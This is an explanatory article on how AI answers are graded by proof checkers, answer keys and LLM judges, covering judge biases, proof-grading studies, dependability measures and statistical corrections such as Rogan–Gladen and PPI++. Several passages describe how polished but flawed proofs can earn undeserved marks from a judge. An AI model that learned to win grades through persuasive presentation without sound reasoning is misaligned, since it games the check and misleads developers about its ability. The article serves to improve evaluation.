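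| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the earlier ones | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Tests and exact answers | The result is right, or the program works on the tested inputs | Bad reasoning, lucky guesses, memorised answers, untested inputs |
| Judge with a reference answer | The answer seems to match a known solution | Subtle errors, and valid solutions that take another route |
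| Judge without a reference | The answer looks right to the judge | Errors that the judge would make too |
| General preference | A reader liked the answer | Any error the reader doesn't notice |

Lean, the best-known proof checker, has its own formal language. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have read the proof in that time, and a persuasive style would not have affected the result.

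People still have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem. A proof checker also can't check proofs in ordinary language, which is how most people and assistants write them. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, compared the two kinds of proof on problems from the Putnam, an American university contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, proved almost 83% of the problems tested, while the best model built for formal proofs proved less than 19%. AI has since become far better at formal proof, but a score on a formal-proof test still depends on skill at writing Lean as well as at mathematics.

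Exact answers are much easier to check, although a program that compares characters will reject some right ones, such as "all real numbers except −4" when the answer key has (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) therefore used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare final answers with the answer key. The model agreed with people on 791 of 800 solutions, but it only had to recognise equivalent answers, not follow any reasoning.

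### Right answers from bad reasoning

A solution can reach the right answer through two errors that cancel, or by spotting a pattern in small cases and assuming it continues. To measure how often this happens, Dekoninck and colleagues collected solutions with correct final answers to recent contest problems and had people check the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had similar scores for final answers. Also requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

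Two models can also rank differently on final answers and on proofs. Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and had experts grade the models' proofs on 30 advanced problems. o4-mini beat o3 on the short answers, 67.9% to 61.1%, but o3 did better on the proofs, 20.5% to 11.4%. A developer who looked only at final answers would have picked the model that did worse on proofs, though the two tests used different problems and 30 is a small sample.

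Checking answers against a key also can't distinguish reasoning from memory. The 30 advanced problems included six from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which were already public, and 18 new ones. The strongest version of Grok 4 scored 76.2% on the public problems and 11.1% on the new ones. The new problems may have been harder, but Gemini Deep Think's score fell only from 69.0% to 61.1%. Luong and colleagues also rewrote the short-answer problems by changing names and numbers or adding irrelevant details, and every model they tested did worse on the rewritten versions.

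### Does the judge follow the reference?

A reference answer helped GPT-4 reject wrong maths answers in early tests, but this works only if the judge relies on the reference even when the judge disagrees with it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using false answers as references.

They took factual questions from four public collections and replaced each reference with a wrong one. If the right answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement might be another goalkeeper or someone with no connection to football. Thirteen judges then graded two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. Their instructions were to grade by whichever reference they had, so guessing would be right half the time. These are results for science questions with randomly chosen replacements:

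| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning first | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges failed most often when the answer matched the false reference. They marked it wrong, apparently because it contradicted what they had learned in training. The effect was smaller for facts that change quickly, which models probably learn less well. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on these questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although this helped when the false answers were plausible.

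Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not solve the problem. Their results for larger models in the same family support this, but GPT-5, the newest judge they tested, lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four collections, so the problem was largely absent in that model.

The experiment is also harsher than normal use, because most answer keys are right. The more common danger is that a judge whose own answer is wrong will reject a correct reference. In another of the paper's tests, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the key and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. The judge's accuracy was almost the same with either reference. They take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference matches their own answers. But the original reference contradicted the judge's answer on these questions, and the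 judge seems to have followed it about equally well, perhaps because judges are less confident on questions they get wrong.

Real answer keys contain some mistakes, and a judge that overrules one makes the grading more accurate. The overall score doesn't show whether a judge has corrected the key or ignored it. A tester can find out by reading the cases where the judge rejected an answer that plainly matches the key or accepted one that plainly doesn't.

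### Judging without a reference

Some answers are easy to check without solving the problem. If an assistant claims that x = 3 solves an equation, the judge can substitute 3 for x. But if the question asks how many ways twelve people can sit around a table under certain rules, the judge has to do the count or look for a flaw in someone else's. A long argument may contain only one false step, and a judge who could not have solved the problem may well accept that step, as the assistant did.

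Incorrect solutions also rarely come with a warning. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 of them and found only 114 that included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of those were by o3.

Two results from proof grading support the idea that a model's ability to judge a solution depends on its ability to solve the problem. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had o3 both write proofs and grade them out of seven. On problems where its own proof earned two points or fewer, o3 grading without a reference gave other proofs about 1.4 points too many. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by three other models. When grading its own proofs, it presumably missed some of the same errors it had missed when writing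 them.

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of answers labelled by objective correctness rather than taste. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains 350 pairs built from difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding in existing tests. The judge sees each pair in both orders. GPT-4o, a leading model when the test appeared, often did only slightly better than guessing, and reward models were right on 59% to 64% of pairs.

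Leading judges have since improved enormously. Norman and colleagues ran JudgeBench in their 2026 audit, alongside the older MT-Bench comparisons, whose labels are human preferences:

| Judge | Agreement with human preferences | Agreement with JudgeBench's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |

The three judges agree with people's preferences about equally well, but DeepSeek V3.2 is about 17 points behind the other two on objective correctness. A developer who chose a judge for reasoning tasks by its agreement with ordinary voters would miss this gap.

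A score of 96% doesn't show that judges can now do without a reference, because the questions date from 2024 or earlier and the best judges can probably answer most of them unaided. The gains from upgrading a leading assistant should appear on problems that the old version could not solve, and a judge of similar ability may not be able to solve them either.

### Grading proofs

Contest proofs are a good test of judges because experts can grade them fairly consistently and a judge can't grade them just by checking the final line. Ma and colleagues collected 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, along with three proofs of each problem, one each from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem. When two experts graded the same proof, their grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the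 time.

The researchers then varied what LLM judges could see. These are the judges' average errors, in points out of seven:

| Besides the problem and the proof, the judge saw | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 2.11 | 3.00 |
| A reference solution | 1.33 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| The marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.83 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.34 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, probably because it lists the points for each partial result. Taking the median of five grades from o3, given both documents each time, reduced the error slightly further, to 0.93. Ma and colleagues call this grader ProofGrader.

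Without either document, o3 scored weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too high on average, and scored strong proofs 0.8 points lower than it did with the documents. Such errors understate real progress. If an assistant's typical proof improved from one point to six, a judge with these errors would report a rise from about 2.7 to 5.2, half the true gain.

The same judge can also give a higher score to an answer whose reasoning is no better. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's grades with and without the documents differed most. In 80% of them, sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. Without the documents, o3 graded one such proof "essentially correct" and gave it full marks. With them, it identified a key inequality that could fail and gave the proof one point. An assistant that learned to write such proofs would gain several points when o3 graded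 without the documents, even if it could not prove anything more than before.

Even ProofGrader sometimes gave high marks to solutions whose structure matched the marking scheme but whose central claim was false. It could also be too harsh, for example when a solution began with a failed attempt before succeeding. Some of its accuracy comes from using the same marking schemes as the experts. When the researchers gave a single o3 judge newly generated schemes instead, its average error rose from 0.96 points to between 1.16 and 1.20.

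Dekoninck and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Their corpus contains 5,062 proofs by AI models, which 13 former olympiad competitors and finalists in national selection marked as correct or incorrect. On 292 of these proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time without seeing a solution. Pairs of human judges who marked the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. But only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have agreed with the human verdict 64% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did (61.4%).

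Adding a reference solution barely changed these results, raising o3's accuracy by 2.8 points and lowering GPT-5's by 0.3. This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, but the judges here had an easier task, because they needed to find only one serious error to reject a proof. Giving a proof three points out of seven also requires knowing how far it got towards a solution, which a marking scheme describes.

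University mathematics is harder for LLM judges to grade. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts, each grading in their own field, spent more than 1,000 hours on the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. Seven LLM judges graded the same proofs using problem-specific rubrics that the experts had refined. Even the strongest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

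The judges' errors depended on the subject. Several were much too generous in combinatorics, where the models had often failed, and some were too strict in complex analysis, where experts accept standard steps without a full derivation. The generosity arises partly because a lenient judge can only raise scores where there are bad proofs to pass. It will still tend to make a judge understate an assistant's progress in the assistant's weakest subjects, because the judge was already passing many of the bad proofs that the new version has replaced with good ones.

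### Why averages can agree when single grades do not

Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro for their proof problems, giving it a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 public models, the average grades it gave correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. But the grader missed high-level logical errors in some solutions and was too harsh on some correct but unconventional ones. The researchers advise using it alongside human graders when the grade of a particular solution matters.

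Both findings can be true because errors on single proofs partly cancel in an average. If the errors are independent and no model gets more generous treatment than another, the expected correlation is roughly:

correlation = s / √(s² + e² / n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the models' true averages, e is the standard deviation of the grader's error on one proof, and n is the number of proofs per model. On the advanced problems, the experts' averages for the 14 models ranged from 2.9% to 65.7% of the available points, so s is about 1.2 points out of seven. If the grader were typically off by two points on each proof, a single grade would be nearly useless, but the grader's averages over 30 proofs would still have a correlation of about 0.95 with the experts' averages.

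Much of the high correlation comes from the wide range of ability among the models, as in AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena. Without the top model, which was far ahead of the others, s falls to about 0.7 points and the same poor grader would have a correlation of 0.89. The error in each model's average would be about 0.37 points (2 / √30), so the grader could easily misorder two versions whose true averages differed by 0.2. When Luong and colleagues used their real grader on 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. These systems may have been more alike than the public models, though the paper doesn't report how widely their scores varied.

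Luong and colleagues tested models on 1,000 single proofs that experts had graded. The models had to sort each proof into one of four classes, from correct to incorrect, without a reference or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the right class 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Luong and colleagues point out that the lack of a reference explains some of the contrast with the high correlations. Averaging also explains some of it.

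*QEDBENCH* has a clear example of errors that cancel. Of the seven judges, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, with 72.2% against 67.7%. It also passed 39.6% of the proofs that experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Per 1,000 proofs, that works out as:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 594 | 83 | 677 |
| Experts fail | 128 | 195 | 323 |
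| Total | 722 | 278 | 1,000 |

The judge is wrong about 211 proofs, more than a fifth, but its pass rate is off by only 4.5 points because most of the errors cancel. The errors would still matter to a student whose proof it graded, and if a developer trained a model on its grades, 128 of every 1,000 proofs would earn a reward despite being bad.

The errors do not cancel if the grader favours one assistant's way of writing, however many proofs it grades.

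### Right once or right every time?

Average accuracy leaves open whether an assistant fails on the same questions each time or on different ones. Suppose two assistants each answer half of all attempts correctly. The steady one always solves the same half of the problems, while the erratic one has an even chance on every problem at every attempt:

| Measured over eight attempts per problem | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
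|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Right at least once | 50% | 99.6% |
| Right every time | 50% | 0.4% |

A mathematician with a proof checker would prefer the erratic assistant, because the checker discards the failures and one success is enough. A company that uses an assistant to pay invoices without supervision would prefer the steady one, because the company can find out in advance which kinds of invoice not to give it.

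An upgrade that raises only the best of many attempts does little for a user who has no good way to choose between them. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts graded them all. The best proof of each problem earned 4.62 points on average. When an LLM judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" chose among the 16, its choices averaged 2.48 points, while the proofs chosen by ProofGrader averaged 4.14.

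*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how dependably models answer questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged 86% on this measure.

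To see how the two figures are related, let p be a model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. Its score for being right on all of k attempts is the average of pᵏ over the questions. Two models with 97% average accuracy can then differ widely:

| Attempts | Errors equally likely on every question | Errors always on the same 3% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 89% | 97% |
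| 16 | 61% | 97% |

Real models fall between these extremes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four attempts. If its errors had been spread evenly across questions, it would have answered only 91.5% correctly all four times, so it mostly failed on the same questions each time. Asking again and taking the most common answer would hardly help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right on 68.7% of single attempts and answered 52.6% of questions correctly on all four. Many of its errors occurred on some attempts but not others, so repeated attempts would correct some of them.

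The variants lower the scores further. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 97.5% for four attempts at one question to 92.4% for whole families of questions. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on others in the same family. A small change in the wording or the picture often turned a reliable success into a reliable failure, which suggests that the model had the skill but could not always apply it.

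This measure can show developers a gain that average accuracy misses. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, accuracy on single attempts rose from 96.8% to 97.8%, which is within the margin of error if the two scores are treated as separate samples. The share of families with all 16 answers right rose from 83.4% to 92.4%, which exceeds its margin of error. Both models got at least one answer right in every family, so a best-case score would have shown no change.

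Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small group of models had failed, so these rates don't show how often the models fail at easy questions in general. More than half of the questions include an image, and misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which means much of the test measures visual perception rather than reasoning. On text-only question families, the nine best models scored 83% to 97%. Refusals also count as failures, and they lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points.

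People might not do much better under the same rule. Four people each answered one question from every family, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 families (63%). That figure combines answers from different people, whereas the models' scores come from repeated attempts by the same model, and no one person was asked to answer all four variants four times.

How much a model reasons before it answers also has a large effect on dependability. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 63.1% of families at its low reasoning setting and in 80.5% at its high setting. The rise was from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A developer who tested the old assistant at a low setting and the new one at a high setting could report a large gain in dependability that came entirely from the setting.

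## How is a judge tested, and can its errors be corrected?

A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another, so a developer has to test it on the kind of answers it will judge. The test needs a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. This sample shows how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, and the developer can use those error rates to correct the judge's results.

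The sample should be drawn at random from the answers of the models being compared. Answers from a public benchmark are easier to get, but a judge may treat them differently. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of pairs from MT-Bench and on 25.3% of the harder pairs from JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict less often on JudgeBench (2.2%) than on MT-Bench (3.8%).

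Several people then label each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer or what the judge decided. This is slow. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed 20 graduate-level researchers comparing answers. Each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of varied ability, and 10.4 minutes when one model wrote both. At the slower rate, three labels on each of 200 pairs would take 104 hours.

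Human labels contain errors too, so the developer measures how well the labelers agree with one another before testing the judge. Feng and colleagues found that, on complex tasks, people's verdicts on the same pair conflicted 33% of the time when its order was swapped. If labelers agree barely more often than chance, the question may be too vague, and clearer instructions will help more than a better judge.

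The developer then checks four things about the judge: its kappa with the human labels, whether it gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated, whether its verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, and how it rates pairs of equal quality. The developer can rerun all four checks on the same human labels whenever the judge changes. Companies sometimes update the models they host without announcing it, so old results may not apply to the current judge.

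### An audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran most of these checks in their audit in March and April 2026. The table shows six of the 21 judges. Repeatability and position bias come from MT-Bench. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from 0.5 when every pair is shown in both orders.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability | Position bias |
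|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, explains only a small part of this gap. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), guesses would match about a third of the time, and 84.9% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.77 instead of 0.51. Most of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

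A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to roughly 67% agreement over all pairs, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. People in that study agreed with one another 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45. The human figure has to be given first because a kappa near 0.5 looks poor beside "85% agreement" but is about what another person would achieve on these questions.

The ranking of the judges depended heavily on the benchmark. The paper's abstract gives the largest move as 14 places, but its tables show Llama 3.3 70B falling 15, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. Part of the reordering is noise, because neighbouring kappas among the 21 on MT-Bench differ by only 0.7 points on average, while each has a standard error of at least 1.4 points. Llama's fall on JudgeBench is far too large to be noise. The progress of OpenAI's judges barely showed on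 MT-Bench, where GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. On JudgeBench, their kappas were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606.

Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly repeatable but severely biased towards one position. Qwen gave almost identical verdicts every time, yet one position won about 69% of its comparisons.

From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a minimum protocol for anyone who wants to use an LLM judge:

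1. Report kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha, beside raw agreement and treat it as the main figure.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with caching off so that the system can't return a stored answer.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one labelled by preference and one by correctness.
5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

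These steps take little work because public benchmarks already have labels, but they don't show how the judge rates a developer's own models. The limit in the last step is also loose, since a position bias of 0.10 means one position can win 60% of the time. The audit limited or switched off reasoning for several judges, which might do better with full reasoning.

### Pairs with no better answer

Adding an apology to a copy of an answer tests for one known bias. A more general test is to give the judge two answers of equal quality and count how often it picks a winner. The simplest such pair is an answer and an exact copy of it.

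Passing that test means very little on its own. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 40 pairs of identical answers, and it called every pair a tie. They then gave it 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. It declared a winner every time, and on 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position even after the answers were swapped. Developers therefore need test pairs that are equally good but worded differently, which are harder to make because someone has to confirm that the answers are equally good.

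A judge can also pass by declaring too many ties. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5 32B wrongly preferred one of two equal answers in 26% of trials. Stricter instructions cut this to zero, but they also reduced how often the judge recognised an answer that met one extra requirement, from 94% to 50%. Most of the missed cases became ties. Such a judge would seldom report a false gain but would miss many small real ones.

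Usami and colleagues therefore paired each test of equal answers with a test of unequal ones. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, and had two Qwen judges compare each good answer with an exact copy and with a worse answer of similar length. Neither judge ever preferred a copy. They picked the better answer 82% and 87% of the time under neutral instructions, and 59% and 79% of the time under strict ones.

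A judge can pass a test overall and still do badly on one kind of task. In a further test of 485 questions, another judge met the targets for both equal and unequal pairs, but under the strict instructions it picked the better answer on only 58 of 154 questions about following precise instructions. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes free software that automates similar tests. The software edits answers, sometimes preserving their meaning and sometimes changing it, then checks whether the judge's score changes only when it should.

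### Can the judge replace a person?

None of these measures includes a threshold for when a judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test that compares the judge with individual people. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 labelled items.

Suppose three experts and a judge have each labelled 100 pairs. The test sets one expert aside and compares, pair by pair, how well that expert and the judge agree with the other two experts. If the judge does better on 15 pairs, the expert does better on 20, and they tie on 65, the judge is 5 percentage points behind, though with sampling error the gap could be about 15 points. The test repeats this for each expert and corrects for making several comparisons.

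The judge beats an expert if it trails the expert by clearly less than a fixed allowance. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers, because a cheap substitute is more attractive when human labels are expensive. The judge in the example therefore beats the expert despite doing slightly worse, but with the same results it would lose to a crowd worker. A judge passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the people it is compared with.

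Even with the 20-point allowance, none of six models, including GPT-4o, passed the test on MT-Bench comparisons when judging without worked examples. This is much less favourable than the early finding that GPT-4 agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other. But only 120 pairs were available, each rated by about two experts, and a small sample makes the test hard to pass. A failure means that the evidence doesn't support replacing people with the judge, but it doesn't prove that the judge is worse.

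The test also needs the same people to label many of the items, which rarely happens when thousands of users each cast a few votes. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how far Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the test can rule out a loss of agreement greater than:

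allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If people agree at 0.60, the allowed loss is 0.04, so the mixed panel must clearly stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) if each judge used its best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the best of up to five prompts was chosen using the same data, and a prompt can come out best partly by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. All the text judges passed at labelling restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging persuasiveness.

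One dataset had independent correct labels for its images, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. In simulations, a judge that was better than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while a worse judge passed less than 5% of the time.

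The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree with each other, because the allowed loss grows with their disagreement. A judge that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was 0.12 or less on several sets of preferences between AI-generated images, videos or voices.

### When people disagree for good reasons

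People may label the same item differently because someone was careless, because they read a vague question differently, or because they want different things. Evaluators usually combine these labels into one "gold" label per item, generally by majority, and score the judge against it. The judge then counts as wrong even when many reasonable people gave the same answer.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found that common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several valid ratings. A developer can collect the data for such a method by letting each person mark every rating they consider reasonable instead of forcing a single choice.

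Majority labels can also greatly distort a win rate. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer the new assistant's answer. A judge that matches the majority perfectly would report a win rate of 100%, although the assistant would get only 60% of the votes. A developer who wants to predict votes has to calibrate the judge against individual votes.

If people fall into groups with different needs, a judge may represent only the largest group. In a simulation of two such groups, Omar and colleagues found that a judge following the larger group passed their test at high rates, while one following the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. They suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from that group. If nobody recorded the groups, the developer can reject judges that lower agreement and judges that raise it too much,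 since an unusually consistent panel has lost some of the variety in people's views.

### Correcting a win rate

A faulty judge can still give a useful result if the developer knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

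Let θ be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new assistant, leaving out ties. Sensitivity is then the share of those comparisons in which the judge agrees, and specificity is the same for the comparisons in which people prefer the old one. The judge votes for the new assistant when it recognises a real win or mistakes a loss for a win, so its win rate p is:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

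Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose sensitivity is 0.8, specificity is 0.7, and people have no preference overall, so θ is 50%. The judge's win rate is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 55%. The formula corrects this to (0.55 − 0.3) / 0.5, or 50%. The apparent gain came entirely from the judge mistaking losses for wins more often than wins for losses, perhaps because the new assistant writes longer answers.

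The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. J is also the fraction of a real change that appears in the judge's win rate, so with a J of 0.5, a true gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 5. Dividing by J corrects for this but also magnifies any error in p, so the correction works badly with a weak judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with every corrected result.

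Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a small calibration set, and their errors add to the uncertainty. If m₁ calibration pairs are ones where people prefer the new assistant and m₀ are ones where they prefer the old, the standard error after correction is roughly:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ) / J

Only the first term shrinks as the judge makes more comparisons. In the example, suppose the judge compares 2,000 pairs and people have labelled 200 others, 100 of each kind. The uncorrected interval runs from 52.8% to 57.2%, which is narrow but excludes the true value. The corrected interval runs from 37.3% to 62.7%. A million more comparisons by the judge would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

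The same problem affects safety limits. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, account for these three sources of error when testing whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The safety judge that Lin and colleagues checked on 500 answers caught 98.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 13.7% of the safe ones. If a model fails 5% of the time, this judge flags about 17.9% of its answers. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, a developer with 10,000 judged answers needs the judge to flag fewer than 14.8% of them. A model would need a true failure rate of only about 1.3% to reach that figure, so many models that meet the limit would not pass the test. Almost all of the gap between 17.9% and 14.8% comes from uncertainty about the 13.7% false-flag rate, which was estimated from 314 labelled answers.

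### Adding judge verdicts to a human sample

In the win-rate example, the Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the 200 human labels alone, which runs from 43.1% to 56.9%. The developer would have done better to ignore the judge. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by starting from the human result and using the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human win rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate on the labelled pairs)

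The bracket shows whether the labelled pairs happened to favour one assistant. Suppose people prefer the new assistant on 54% of the labelled pairs. The judge prefers it on 60% of those pairs but only 57% of the unlabelled pairs, which suggests that the labelled sample slightly favoured the new assistant by chance. If λ is 1, the estimate falls by three points to 51%. If the judge is biased towards the new assistant equally in both samples, the bias cancels in the subtraction.

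The number λ controls how much to trust the judge. A version called PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. For a useless judge, that value is close to zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels. These are the expected intervals for the example, in which the true win rate is 50%:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2,000 judge verdicts, uncorrected | 52.8% to 57.2% |
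| The same, with the Rogan–Gladen correction | 37.3% to 62.7% |
| 200 human labels alone | 43.1% to 56.9% |
| Human labels and judge verdicts, with PPI++ | 43.9% to 56.1% |

The 2,000 verdicts improve the human result only about as much as 60 more human labels would. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the 200 labels and 2,000 verdicts together would give about the same precision as 760 human labels. The calibration labels limit the precision in both cases, because PPI++ can remove only the part of their sampling error that the judge's verdicts predict.

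When human labels are very scarce, other methods accept a little bias to get a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. Allowing the error rates to vary with the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

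### Using one model's calibration for another

Labelling a calibration set for every new model version is expensive, so developers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. This is safe only if the error rates are the same for every version.

Suppose assistants A and B both answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from each. It rejects 80% of A's wrong answers but only 60% of B's, because B's mistakes sound more convincing:

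| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Judge's raw score | 62% | 70% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 71% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 60% |

With A's error rates, the formula gives B a score of (0.70 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 71%. The developer would announce a false gain of 11 points. The raw scores differed by 8 points, so the correction made the comparison worse by dividing a false difference by a J of 0.7.

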